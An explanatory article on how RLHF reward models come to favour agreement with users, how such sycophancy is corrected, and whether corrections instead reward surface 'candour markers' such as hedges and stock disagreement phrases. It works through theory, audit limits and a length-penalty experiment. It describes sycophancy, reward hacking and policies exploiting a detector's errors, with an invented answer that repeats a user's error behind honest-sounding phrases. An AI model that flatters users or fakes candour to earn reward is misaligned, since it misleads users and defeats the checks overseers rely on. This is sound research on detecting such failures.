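# Whether reward models corrected against agreement learn to pay for the appearance of honesty

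## How reward models come to pay for agreement, and how this is corrected

A language model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further, usually in two steps. They first show it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then train it on judgements about which of two answers is better. The best-known form of the second step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It uses a reward model, a network that scores an answer to a user's message with a single number. This network is usually a language model with a new final layer. Training then adjusts the assistant, known as the policy, so that its answers get high scores.

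A reward model's score stands in for a quality that nobody can write down as a formula, and reward models often score the wrong things. One of the best documented errors is a preference for answers that agree with the user. A policy trained on such scores can drift towards sycophancy, which means siding with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. Researchers have proposed many ways to correct this error, but it is much less clear whether the corrected model favours honest answers or only answers that sound honest.

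### Learning a score from pairs of answers

The raw material is a large set of comparisons. Each holds a user's message, two answers to it and a label for the answer that a rater preferred. The rater may be a paid crowdworker, a user of the product or another AI model. Most developers fit the reward model to these labels with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, set out in essentially this form:

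P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. σ(2 − 1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose A in about 73 cases out of 100. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. If the rater chose A, the training penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty over all pairs as small as possible.

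The formula can also be used to estimate the reward gap from raters' choices. If raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60 times in 100, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. But the labels don't record why raters chose an answer. They may have liked its accuracy, length or warmth, and the reward model can learn to reward any feature that tends to appear in the chosen answers. A feature that is rewarded in place of the quality developers want is called a proxy.

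### Optimising against the score

In reinforcement learning the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With nothing to hold it back, this process can end in odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty. In the form given by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, the policy π maximises

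average score − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of its starting point π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls this penalty the main tool used in practice against over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

The best policy under this objective has a known form. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Small differences in score can therefore become large differences in behaviour. Take the gap of 0.41 from above, and a policy that starts out agreeing with a mistaken user half the time. With β = 1 the ideal policy agrees 60% of the time, which only reproduces the raters' leaning. With β = 0.1 it agrees 98% of the time. (The example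 assumes that every agreeing answer scores exactly 0.41 more than every correcting one, and that training reaches the optimum. Real runs only approach it.)

Best-of-N selection uses the reward model without training the policy. The policy drafts N answers to the same message, and the system keeps the one with the highest score, so only the ranking matters. If each draft has a 50% chance of agreeing with the user, and drafts that agree always score higher than drafts that correct the user, even if only slightly, the draft selected from four will agree 94% of the time.

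In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically that, for both methods, optimisation raises agreement when agreeing answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring answers that the starting policy produces. The size of the effect also depends on how divided the starting policy is between agreeing and correcting. If it almost never endorses a false claim, there is little agreement to amplify. To see how common the condition is, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of several factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N selection then increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

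### Where the leaning comes from

The standard account goes back to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public preference dataset from the AI developer Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features. They then fitted a statistical model to find which features predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors. But the effects were small, with no single feature changing the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6%, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

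The same researchers tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's error usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions it still lost 45% of the time. Both kinds of correction were true, so the difference in how often they won came from the added explanation.

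Newer work suggests that raters favour agreement less than earlier work implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to rate how far each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. It then measured how much more often raters preferred the more validating answer than the less validating one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public comparison site) and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally validating, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, whereas Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured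 the less validating one.

These figures weaken the idea that people simply like flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement itself earns reward. The figures also complicate any remedy, because agreeing with a user who is wrong (regressive agreement) can look much the same as agreeing with a user who is right (progressive agreement), and a correction that reduces both makes the assistant less accurate.

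Some sycophancy arises before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three open model families after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. All three families learned directly from preference pairs, by methods that need no separate reward model, so the result is better evidence about preference data than about optimisation against a reward model's score. It still means that a corrected reward model will often be used to train a policy that is already sycophantic.

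Recent reward models still favor agreement, whatever the origin of this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, each on questions where it scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no view. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models sided with the user in 24 to 63% of cases.

### The families of correction

An agreement correction is any change to a reward model's data, training or scores that aims to stop it favouring agreement. The most direct kind changes the comparisons used for training. Developers can add pairs in which the user says something false and the preferred answer corrects them, or relabel old pairs in which raters rewarded undeserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest a milder variant, in which developers sort the data by type of claim and reweight it so that the pressure to agree is not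 concentrated where users need correcting.

Counterfactual pairs are a more controlled version of the same idea. Bharadwaj and colleagues have a language model rewrite an answer to strengthen one feature, such as flattery, while changing as little else as possible. They mark the rewritten answer as the loser and train on the pair. In one sample, the rewritten answer to a question about the benefits of exercise opens with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a related method of finding irrelevant features that affect a given reward model's scores and adding them to answers that had already lost.

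Other researchers leave the labels alone and add a term to the training objective, or restructure the model, to make the score independent of agreement. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) formally defines the aim as counterfactual invariance, which means that the score must not change when only an irrelevant feature does. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) pursues this by separating the parts of the model's internal representation that should determine the score from those that should not. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses a method from information theory. Both papers test the result on a sycophantic phrase that the researchers insert into the data. In the test of the factored representation, the phrase opens 80% of the winning answers and 20% of the losing ones. An inserted phrase is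 a narrower target than agreement as people express it, since an answer can side with the user in any words.

Another correction is to measure agreement and subtract it from the reward. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a small classifier on a reward model's internal activations to recognise sycophantic answers, and replaced the reward R with R − λS, where S is the classifier's output and λ its weight. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that keeps optimisation from raising agreement with false claims above its starting level. In the numerical example above, this penalty equals the gap, 0.41. They warn that any practical detector of agreement makes systematic errors, and that a policy trained against the detector may learn to exploit them.

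Activation projection reaches inside the reward model instead. Fein and colleagues average the model's final-layer activations over answers that have a feature and over answers that lack it, take the difference between the two averages and scale it to length 1. This gives a direction p. For each new answer with activation vector h, the reward model then computes its score from

h − (p·h)p

which is h with its component along p taken out. In two dimensions, with p = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the score would rest on (0, 4). The method suits features that a single direction captures well. Agreement does not seem to be one of them, for Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with mistaken users this way without giving up some of the useful agreement or paying another cost.

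When an AI judge supplies the labels or scores, developers can correct for agreement by writing a rubric in ordinary language, instructing the judge to mark down any answer that endorses a false claim. Sharma and colleagues tried something similar with the Claude 2 reward model. Before every conversation, they added a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant accepts. Rubrics can also do harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. A small model trained on rubrics that stressed these values gave undeserved agreement slightly more often than one trained on rubrics that played them down.

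### Candour markers

All these methods act on agreement, and none guarantees what a reward model will favour in its place. Corrections for length offer a precedent, since some reward models trained not to favour long answers now prefer short wrong answers to long correct ones. With agreement, an obvious candidate is the sound of honesty. Candour markers are surface signs of honesty that a writer can add without changing the answer:

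- a hedge, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…", the wording that Fein and colleagues use in their tests;
- a stock disagreement phrase, such as "I have to push back on that";
- corrective framing, which presents the answer as the repair of an error, as in "Many people get this wrong".

Such phrases are fine when they are true, since an assistant should say when it is in doubt or disagrees. It would be a problem if a reward model rewarded the phrases whether or not the assistant doubted or disagreed. Lambert lists hedging and self-doubt alongside sycophancy among the recurring habits of over-optimised early chat models, so policies can evidently learn phrases of this kind, but this is not evidence that correcting a reward model against agreement taught them.

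A question from Sharma and colleagues' tests makes the problem concrete. China was the largest producer of rice in 2020. Suppose a user writes, "I think India was the largest producer of rice in 2020. Is that right?", and the reward model has to score two invented answers:

| Type of answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Honest and plain | No. China was the largest producer of rice in 2020. |
| Wrong, with candour markers | I have to push back a little here, because many people get this wrong. I can't be entirely certain, but the largest producer in 2020 was India. |

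The wrong answer contains all three kinds of marker, so its phrasing suggests disagreement, but it fully repeats the user's mistake. If the user had named China, the honest answer would have been a plain yes, and an answer with the same markers could have falsely contradicted the user.

Before any correction, a reward model that favors agreement may well score the answer that names India higher. A correction that works on the substance of answers should reverse that preference. One that has only taught the model what disagreement sounds like may leave the preference in place, or even strengthen it. The comparison therefore tests whether the corrected model rewards the honest answer or the appearance of honesty.

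## Why a correction can shift reward onto markers of candour: the theory

A correction can push a policy towards candour markers in two ways. First, the reward model can learn to reward markers if the new training pairs penalise agreement and the winning answers also tend to contain markers. This is mainly a risk when developers change the comparisons. Second, the reward model may already reward markers, but the reward for agreement has been suppressing their use. Weakening the reward for agreement then makes markers more common, which is mainly a risk when developers subtract agreement from the score. Small models with invented numbers can show how each mechanism works, but not how often or how strongly it happens in practice.

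### Teaching a new preference

Developers who want pairs in which the winning answer corrects the user may ask a language model to write them, and its corrections may often open with a phrase such as "I have to push back on that". Suppose that exactly one answer in each pair contains the phrase, and that this answer wins 90% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model is so simple that it registers only the phrase, giving w points to an answer that has it and none to an answer that lacks it. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts that the answer with the phrase wins with probability σ(w), and the best fit sets this to 0.9:

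w = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

Training a policy on this score multiplies its odds of using the phrase by e^(w/β), which is 9 at β = 1 and 81 at β = 0.5. A policy that used the phrase in 5% of its answers before training will use it in about 32% at β = 1 and 81% at β = 0.5.

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any behaviour g, whether agreement or a stock phrase, ideal training changes its average by

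Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the starting policy's answers and Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the same answers. In the example at β = 1, the covariance is 0.05 × 0.95 × (9 − 1) = 0.38 and Z is 1.4, which gives a rise of 27 percentage points, from 5% to 32%. The factor 0.05 × 0.95 shows why the starting rate matters. A policy that used the phrase in only one answer in a thousand would end at about 0.9% with β = 1 and 7.5% with β = 0.5. Developers who also use the new corrections as examples for supervised fine-tuning would therefore add to the problem, since the policy would start reinforcement learning with the phrase already in its repertoire.

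A real reward model registers far more than one phrase, so it could in principle give the credit to accuracy. Whether it does depends on the data. Let the score be w_m for a marker plus w_c for a correct answer, and suppose that in every pair one answer is correct and has the marker while the other is wrong and lacks it. If the correct answer wins 90% of the time, the best fit requires

w_m + w_c = ln 9

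and the data have nothing further to say about how the 2.2 points divide. The three reward models below fit the training pairs equally well, but differ completely on a pair like the one about rice, where the wrong answer has the markers and the correct one is plain.

| Weight on marker | Weight on correctness | Predicted chance that a plain correct answer beats a wrong one with a marker |
|---|---|---|
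| 0 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 50% |
| 2.2 | 0 | 10% |

More pairs of the same kind would not settle how reward is split between the features. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) treat this as part of a wider problem, which is that many different reward functions can explain the same preferences however large the sample, so an irrelevant feature can look just like a relevant one. Other parts of the training process then determine the split. For instance, a mild penalty on large weights would favour an even split.

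It does help to include pairs that set a plain correct answer against a wrong answer with the marker. If the correct answer also wins 90% of these comparisons, then w_c − w_m = 2.2 as well, and the only solution puts all the weight on correctness. Pairs that differ only in flattery also avoid the problem, as long as the rewriting changes nothing else. The risk arises when the honest answers in the correction data are phrased in similar ways.

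### Releasing an old preference

A correction can also raise the use of markers without changing the reward model's view of them at all. Lamparth and colleagues call the general pattern reward bias substitution, and they work it out exactly in a model with three features: the one that developers remove, a second proxy, and a third feature that determines true quality. The labels and numbers here are an illustration. Let the three features be agreement, markers and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations from its average in the starting policy's answers. True quality is accuracy alone, but the reward model adds up all three:

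r = agreement + markers + accuracy

Suppose that, among the starting policy's answers, agreement has a correlation of −0.5 with markers, since an answer that announces disagreement seldom agrees. Let its correlation with accuracy be 0.2, since users are right more often than wrong. Markers and accuracy are uncorrelated, and β is 4. If the features follow a joint normal distribution, the ideal trained policy moves the average of each feature by

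(its own weight + the sum of each other feature's weight × its correlation with that feature) / β

Before the correction, markers therefore rise by (1 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.125. Deleting agreement from the score removes the −0.5, so markers rise by 1/4 = 0.25 instead.

| Average in the policy's answers | Trained on the old score | Trained on the corrected score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.175 | −0.075 | −0.25 |
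| Markers | 0.125 | 0.25 | +0.125 |
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The correction reduces agreement to below its starting level, as intended. But the old reward for agreement had counteracted the reward for markers, and without it the policy moves twice as far towards markers as before. Accuracy falls a little because some of the agreement was correct. The weight on markers is 1 throughout, so a developer who inspected the reward model would see no increase in how much it rewards them.

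Both changes are proportional to 1/β. At β = 1, markers would rise by half a standard deviation and accuracy would fall by a fifth. The signs depend on the correlations. If agreeing answers were less accurate on average, deleting agreement would raise accuracy. If they contained more markers than correcting answers did, markers would fall. This could happen with hedges, because a policy that agrees with a mistaken user may well hedge while doing so. Stock disagreement phrases are much less likely to accompany agreement. Lamparth and colleagues say that such constructions are "not intended as empirical models of RLHF", and the 0.125 is not a forecast.

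The correction changes markers by −ρa/β, where ρ is the correlation between agreement and markers and a is the deleted weight on agreement. This change does not depend on the reward model's weight on markers. If that weight were zero, the old score would have pushed markers down to −0.125, and the correction would let them return to zero, their level in the starting policy. Markers would rise by the same 0.125, even though the corrected reward model did not reward them. Comparing policies trained with and without the correction can therefore reveal the rise, but not whether the corrected reward model favours markers. To find that out, developers also need to compare the corrected policy with the policy before any reward training.

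### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues sort corrections by comparing the policy trained on the corrected score with the one trained on the old score. They measure how true quality changes and whether any irrelevant feature other than the target changes.

| | No other proxy moves | Another proxy moves |
|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| True quality stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
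| True quality falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

The example above, with more markers and less accuracy, is harmful substitution. Of the other outcomes, success with side effects is the easiest to mistake for clean success, because users do get better answers while the new habit grows unnoticed.

The definition of substitution covers both increases and decreases in the second proxy. In the cases used to prove the main theorem, the second proxy becomes rarer after the correction. A developer worried about imitation honesty is concerned only with increases, so they would need to know the direction of the change as well as whether it counts as substitution.

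Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong, in which case a weaker version would help. It can also happen because the removed feature carries useful information, as agreement does when the user is right, and then a weaker version only reduces the damage. In the three-feature example, deleting half of the reward for agreement would reduce accuracy half as much as deleting all of it, and add half as many markers of candour. No fraction of the correction would improve accuracy.

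### Why an audit set cannot tell them apart

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on an audit set before they train a policy with it. They may count how often it ranks the better answer first, or measure how much its scores still depend on agreement. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score of this kind can distinguish success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. The theorem covers anything that can be calculated from four pieces of information about the audit answers: their old scores r, their corrected scores r′, their features Φ and even their true quality q, which developers rarely know. In symbols, an audit result has the form

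B = f(joint distribution of r, r′, q and Φ in the audit set)

The outcome depends on how the features correlate in the answers of the policy that developers are about to train. The proof holds the audit set, the reward model, the correction and β fixed, and varies only the starting policy. The version below keeps the labels and β = 4 from above, but reverses the sign of one correlation from the published proof so that markers rise instead of falling.

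| Correlation of agreement with markers | Correlation of agreement with accuracy | Change in markers | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.125 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.125 | +0.125 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.125 | −0.05 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 | Overcorrection |

In the audit set the three features are uncorrelated, and the reward model's weight on agreement falls from 1 to 0 while the other two weights stay at 1. These results are the same in all four rows because no row changes the audit set or the scores. More questions, or more kinds of question, would make the audit more thorough but would not add the missing correlations.

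Some evidence suggests that this matters outside the proof. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest score on RewardBench, a widely used audit set, produced the weakest policy. The study concerned general quality and involved no correction for agreement, but it shows that a good audit score does not guarantee a good policy.

Ranking tests also miss changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction doubles every score, the ranking and the test result stay the same, but the policy behaves as though β had been halved. In the example of the taught phrase, this would raise its use from 32% of answers to 81%. It can happen unintentionally, because removing a feature usually changes the spread of the scores.

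When a method estimates how strongly scores depend on a feature and then subtracts that amount, the choice of audit set can also change the estimate, and therefore the correction. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' simulations, where the reward depends nonlinearly on the targeted feature, the estimated weight was 1.0 with one audit set and −1.4 with another. The same method lowered true quality with the first set and raised it with the second.

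The impossibility result depends on the audit answers differing from those of the starting policy. If developers draw the audit answers from that policy and know β, they can estimate what a policy trained on either the old or the corrected score would do by weighting each answer by e^(r/β), with that score as r. This works badly when training favours answers that the starting policy seldom gives. If 50 of 1,000 sampled answers contained the taught phrase, those 50 would make up 81% of the weighted total at β = 0.5, so any judgement about the trained policy's accuracy would depend mostly on them.

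A companion theorem states that four things are enough to classify the outcome of a correction: answers from the policy trained on the old score, answers from the policy trained on the corrected score, a measure of true quality and a list of the proxies to watch. The proof is short because the classes of outcome are defined by the changes that these answers reveal. Best-of-N selection can replace full training in the test. The practical difficulty is that someone has to judge true quality by a standard that the reward model does not share, and the list has to include the proxy that changed. A developer who counts hedges and stock disagreement phrases can rule out a shift onto those, but not onto some other way of sounding frank.

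### A correction with a guarantee about agreement

Shapira and colleagues begin from the behaviour they want to prevent. For a message that contains a false claim, they consider every policy that agrees with it no more often than the starting policy did. Among these they choose the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. They prove that there is exactly one such policy, and that developers can obtain it by subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing answer:

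λ = max{0, β × ln(M_agree / M_correct)}

M_agree is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting policy's agreeing answers, and M_correct is the same average over its correcting answers. The exponential gives high-scoring answers much more weight than typical ones. The penalty is zero when ordinary training would not have raised agreement.

The guarantee covers only agreement. The form of the penalty determines what happens to other features. The penalty multiplies the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The proportions among correcting answers stay exactly as ordinary training left them. If training has made markers of candour more common in those answers, they remain more common there, and correcting answers now make up a larger share of the total.

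The earlier policy agrees with a mistaken user half the time, with a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of agreement and β = 0.1. Suppose markers appear in 60% of its correcting answers and 10% of its agreeing ones, and the reward model adds 0.1 to the reward of each answer that contains a marker.

| Policy | Agrees with the false claim | Uses a marker |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 50% | 35% |
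| Trained on the ordinary score | 97% | 25% |
| Trained with the minimal penalty | 50% | 52% |

The penalty returns agreement to exactly 50%, as intended, but marker use more than doubles compared with the ordinary trained policy and ends well above its starting rate. Ordinary training made markers rarer despite the bonus, because it nearly eliminated the correcting answers in which most markers appear. Without the bonus, the corrected policy would use markers 35% of the time, the same as at the start. The rise above the starting rate therefore comes from the reward model's existing bonus for markers, which the penalty cannot remove.

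Staying close to the ordinary trained policy is meant to keep the benefits of training, but it also keeps that policy's bad habits. Nor does the penalty ensure accuracy, since an answer that avoids the question, or replaces the user's error with a different one, counts as not agreeing. A policy that gave in to false claims half the time before reward training may also continue to do so. The penalty applies only where the user's claim is false, so it does not discourage deserved agreement, but this requires someone to know which claims are false. Shapira and colleagues also offer a simpler version with a single λ for all messages containing false claims, which holds agreement down on average but may let it rise on particular questions.

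Everything so far assumes a perfect detector of agreement. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy may exploit a detector's errors, which is especially relevant to candour markers. Suppose the detector counts "I have to push back" as disagreement even though the answer goes on to repeat the user's mistake, so the answer escapes the penalty. With λ = 0.41 and β = 0.1, that answer becomes about 60 times more likely than an equally high-scoring one that the detector flags. The correction itself would then create the reward for markers, even if the original reward model neither favoured nor penalised them. This is an inference from the formula, as Shapira and colleagues have not trained a policy with their penalty and describe their analysis of it as theoretical.

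### Why markers are cheap to fake

*Strategic Classification* (2015) offers a useful way to describe the problem. It treats classification as a game in which one party designs a rule and another adapts to it, as borrowers may do when they learn how a credit score works. A borrower who pays off debts becomes a better risk, which also helps the lender, but one who only makes the file look better gets a higher score while remaining the same risk.

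Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define improvement as changing a feature that can change the true outcome, and gaming as changing one that cannot. To reward improvement without also rewarding gaming, the designer generally has to know which features are causes. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) concludes that designers cannot avoid making assumptions about causal structure.

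Checking a user's claim and correcting it is improvement in this sense because it changes whether the answer is honest, while adding "many people get this wrong" to an otherwise unchanged answer is gaming. The distinction applies even if the policy intends nothing, because training strengthens whatever scores well. Lamparth and colleagues point out that most existing corrections remove whatever is statistically associated with the target in the audit set, while a causal correction would need experiments or assumptions that preference data cannot supply.

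Markers are also easier to produce than true corrections, though this is an inference from how training works. The same five words fit an answer on any subject and require no knowledge of it, while a true correction has to be worked out for each question. The KL penalty makes this difference matter because it penalises moving away from the starting policy. Consider the even split from the earlier table, with 1.1 points each for a marker and for a correct answer, and β = 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of both by nine. A marker that the policy used 5% of the time rises to 32%, but on a hard question that the policy answered correctly 1% of the time, the correct answer rises to only 8%. The marker gains much more even though both earn the same reward. On easy questions the correct answer can gain more, so the incentive to rely on markers is strongest on the questions the policy is least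 likely to answer correctly.

### How far the argument reaches

These theorems establish that substitution can happen and that an audit can miss it, but they don't estimate how often it happens. In the three-feature model, the correction moves markers whenever they have any correlation with agreement. It will therefore rarely leave markers unchanged, but many of the changes will be trivial. A correlation of −0.05 instead of −0.5 would raise markers by about one hundredth of a standard deviation. We can't derive the real correlations from the theory. Lamparth and colleagues observed substitution in a training experiment, but they penalised length and saw expressed confidence replace it, so their evidence doesn't directly concern agreement or markers of candour.

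Corrections can still help under this theory. Where agreement goes together with error, removing the reward for it raises accuracy in the same model that produces substitution elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues retested Fein and colleagues' activation projection as a correction for length. For four of the five reward models, best-of-N selection still chose better answers with the correction than without it. They had no complete record of what else had changed, so they could not say whether the improvement had side effects.

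A rise in markers can help users if, for example, hedges appear when the policy is likely to be wrong. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that many features are partly informative in this way. Their definitions treat such features as relevant to quality, so a shift towards them does not count as substitution. They consider this cautious because it will miss some cases rather than raise false alarms. For candour markers, however, it could miss the main case, in which a phrase starts as a useful signal and loses its value through overuse.

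The same arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose a policy reliably answers 70% of questions correctly and the rest wrongly, and hedges on 10% of those it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. Only 37% of its hedged answers are right, so a user who sees a hedge has good reason to check. Training the policy with β = 0.5 on a reward model that gives hedges 2.2 points regardless of the question raises those hedging rates to 90% and 98%. The policy's accuracy has not changed, but 68% of its hedged answers are now right, compared with 70% of all its answers, so a hedge is nearly worthless as a warning.

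## What happened when length and style were corrected

Much of the experimental work on correcting reward models concerns length. A program can count words exactly, so length is easier to correct than agreement, and the correction is easier to check. Both biases start with a modest lean in the preference data. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which a language model, told to prefer the longer answer, matched 57% of voters' choices in Chatbot Arena. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that share corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.28, smaller than the 0.41 in the earlier example about agreement.

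Training then amplifies the lean. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues concluded from experiments on three datasets that RLHF relies "to a surprising extent" on making answers longer. They also tried a correction, which was to balance the training pairs by length. Lamparth and colleagues collect the results:

| Dataset | Correlation of reward with length, before and after | Change in the reward model's accuracy | How often a simulated judge preferred the new policy to the ordinary one |
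|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 → −0.13 | −8.9 points | not reported |
| Stack | 0.55 → −0.09 | −8.1 points | 57% |
| RLCD | 0.67 → 0.62 | −6.9 points | 44% |

On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted raters' choices 52.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correction barely reduced the bias it targeted and still made the policy worse. Stack was the only dataset where the correction both reduced the bias and improved the policy, but nobody measured what else had changed there.

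Research on image classifiers had already shown that correcting one fault can make another worse. Image classifiers often rely on shortcuts, which are cues that usually appear with an object but aren't part of it, such as a typical background. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Li and colleagues found in 2023 that when training suppressed one labelled shortcut, classifiers relied more heavily on a second, unlabelled one. The classifiers still improved on images that contained neither shortcut. But no policy was trained to score well with these classifiers, so this work could not show what a language model would do when trained against a corrected score.

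### A penalty on length

Lamparth and colleagues ran that experiment. They took Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and trained it against a public reward model from the Skywork family. For each prompt the policy wrote four answers, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average, a method called GRPO. The researchers charged the policy for every token (a word or part of a word) by replacing the reward r with

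r − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

The runs used λ = 0, 4 or 8. At λ = 8, an answer that is 100 tokens longer needs a reward model score eight points higher to offset its length. Each setting had four runs with different random seeds, making twelve runs of 600 steps, all on prompts from one dataset, UltraFeedback.

They then tested each policy on new questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, which asks for short facts in the policy's own words. On TriviaQA, the policy also had to state how likely its answer was to be right. To measure sycophancy, they used a test from Sharma and colleagues, in which they challenged the policy's answers and counted how many correct ones it abandoned.

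| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended and multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU held steady, but the policy got many more TriviaQA questions wrong and became slightly surer of its answers. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success. The policy's stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. If one picks a right and a wrong answer at random, the right one had the higher confidence about 72% of the time at λ = 0 and 65% at λ = 8. Training without the penalty did not cause these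 changes, since the λ = 0 policies match the starting model on both accuracy and confidence.

Lamparth and colleagues class the result as harmful substitution, with confidence as the feature that replaced length. The gap between average confidence and accuracy widened from 0.24 to 0.43. Falling accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase and rising confidence for only 0.04. The accuracy figures alone would suggest overcorrection. Substitution is a plausible reading, but it rests on the small rise in confidence, which is statistically significant at λ = 8.

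The mechanism is also uncertain. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removes hedges and that the reward model gives what remains a higher score, because reward models tend to score confident answers higher. They did not count hedges or test whether the reward model gave higher scores to confident answers from the trained policy. Nor did they measure refusals, which would count as wrong answers on TriviaQA, though they think an increase unlikely. It isn't obvious why a penalty for extra words should make a policy worse at naming a short fact.

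The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. At λ = 8, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52, so the four runs differed a good deal. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence are in the same direction but too small to distinguish from noise. The study covers one policy, one reward model and one training dataset, and a single language model graded the TriviaQA answers.

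The penalty could also have pushed the model toward sycophancy, but the experiment found no significant change. The share of correct answers the model abandoned when challenged rose and then fell as the penalty grew. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant change to the starting model, which already gave way so often that the rate had little room to rise. But a rate of 0.65 leaves some room, and the intervals extend about six points on either side, so the experiment could have missed a modest change in either direction.

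### Corrections that pass an audit and fail in selection

The length penalty was a crude correction that subtracted a fixed amount for each token. Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections that estimate how much a reward model depends on length and then remove that dependence. One is Fein and colleagues' activation projection. The other is a calibration method that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. It fits a smooth curve of reward against length over a large collection of answers and subtracts the curve from the scores.

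Whether the calibration works depends on how one measures the remaining bias. A pooled correlation mixes answers to many different prompts, whereas best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt, as does GRPO when it averages over a group. A pooled correlation can therefore miss a bias that affects both methods. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to a 100-word answer to an easy question and 0 to a 200-word one. On a hard question, it gives 1.5 points to a 300-word answer and 0.5 to a 400-word one. Across all four answers, the correlation between reward and length is zero, but the shorter answer to each question scores a full point higher, so selection would pick it every time.

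The re-test had a similar result. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an even smaller chat model, wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models chose among them with and without each correction. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, which contains general requests, and GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. The researchers fitted each correction on one group of prompts and tested it on another. On AlpacaEval, the calibration cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size within prompts rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

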